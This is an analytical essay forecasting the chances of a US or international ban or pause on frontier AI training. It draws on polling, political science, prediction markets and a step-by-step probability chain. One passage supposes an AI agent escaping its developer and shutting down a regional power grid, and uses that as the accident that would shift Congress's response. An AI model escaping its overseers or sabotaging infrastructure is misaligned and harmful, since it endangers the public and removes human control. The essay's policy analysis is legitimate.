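Public support predicts American legislation only weakly. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, covers 1,779 policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002. Changes that a narrow majority favoured happened about 30% of the time, and those with 80% support about 43%. In 2013, wider background checks on gun buyers had around 90% support in some polls but failed in the Senate, with 54 votes in favour and 60 needed. A training ban is a bigger step than most of the changes in the study and would face richer opponents, so its chance is probably well below 30%.

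Data centres are the closest case in which public opinion and government action moved together. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of adults opposed new ones in their area, up 12 points since early spring, while New York and Texas paused permits for large sites. States can restrict data centres without the federal government, and voters can see the buildings. Mollenkamp's *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts* noted in March that the federal moratorium bill was unlikely to advance under Republican control. Even sympathetic politicians have been cautious about pausing AI itself. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found likely Democratic presidential candidates avoiding Sanders's proposal.

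### How to build a forecast of a US ban

A forecaster can estimate the chance of a ban by breaking its adoption into steps and multiplying their probabilities. For an outright ban on training above a threshold by the end of 2028, the House and the Senate must each pass the bill, the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto, and the law must survive in court.

| Step | Without a major AI accident | After a major AI accident |
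|---|---|---|
| The House passes a ban | 25% | 60% |
| The Senate passes it, if the House has | 10% | 40% |
| The president signs it or Congress overrides him, if both chambers have passed it | 30% | 60% |
| The law survives in court through 2028, if enacted | 70% | 75% |
| All four | 0.5% | 11% |

Each value assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. The third step is 30% even though Trump opposes a ban, because a ban that had passed the Senate would almost certainly have Republican votes, and a president facing that much support in his own party might act differently. If the forecaster instead used 5% because Trump opposes a ban today, the total would be six times smaller.

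If an AI agent escaped from its developer and shut down a regional power grid, House leaders would find it hard to leave a ban in committee. Senate Republicans who previously had no reason to break with the president would have one. Trump might change his mind, or lose so much support that Congress could override his veto. The ban's chances in court would change least, because judges tend to defer to Congress in an emergency but a hurried law would be easier to challenge. Congress can move fast in a crisis, as when it enacted the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks.

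To combine the two columns, the forecaster needs the chance that such an accident happens early enough for Congress to respond. If that chance is 15%, the total chance of a ban is 0.15 × 10.8% + 0.85 × 0.5%, or about 2%, and more than three quarters of that comes from the case in which the accident happens. If it is 30%, the total is about 3.6%. Two people may therefore disagree about the chance of a ban because they disagree about the chance of an accident.

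The chain omits the possibilities that Congress could attach a ban to a spending or defence bill, and that an accident could lead to a licensing law instead. The estimate also depends on how the question is worded. A RAND Forecasting Initiative question on AI legislation before 2026 required passage by both chambers and a signature or veto override, but did not require the law to survive a court challenge. Without that last step, the chance of a ban in the absence of an accident rises from about 0.5% to 0.75%.

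### Which outcomes look likelier

Forecasts with different deadlines are hard to compare directly. If the chance of an event is the same every year, a probability p over T years corresponds to a yearly chance of

1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

| Event | Forecast | Years to deadline | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company pauses some training or research | 13%, June 2026 | 0.6 | 22% |
| The US mandates safety checks | 35%, September 2025 | 3.4 | 12% |
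| An international moratorium | 23%, March 2026 | 7.8 | 3% |
| The US bans AI research | 24%, February 2026 | 11.9 | 2% |
| An international pause in effect on 1 January 2028 | 5%, February 2025 | 2.9 | 2% |

Assuming the same chance every year is crude, since a treaty is less likely next year than in 2032. But the forecasters' order is plausible, with a short company halt most likely, mandatory safety checks next, and a ban or a treaty well behind. Mandatory safety checks are a weaker measure than a conditional limit on training, so the chance of such a limit should be below 12%.

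For the EU, the UK and China, the only guide to whether they will adopt a ban is what their governments can and want to do. The entries in this table are rough judgments for the period to the end of 2028, not forecasts from any panel or market.

| Jurisdiction | Company halt | Conditional limit on training | Outright ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Short halts have happened; a lasting one is unlikely | Possible, mainly after an accident | Very unlikely without an accident |
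| European Union | Would affect few frontier models | Unlikely before a model is on sale | Very unlikely |
| United Kingdom | Depends mostly on Google | Unlikely; compulsory testing would come first | Very unlikely alone |
| China | Likely only if the government wants it | Unlikely while the US has none | Very unlikely alone |
| US and China by treaty | No joint halt announced | Unlikely | Very unlikely |

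The forecasts disagree most about the outright ban and the treaty. Manifold's traders put the yearly chance that the United States bans AI research at 2%. That is about twice the chance the sample chain gives for a ban on frontier training alone, which should be more likely because it forbids less. Either the sample values are too low or the traders overestimate the chance of dramatic events in the 2030s. The traders also consider an international moratorium slightly more likely than an American ban. That makes sense if the United States would stop only together with China, but anyone who thinks verification will take years to build would reverse the order.
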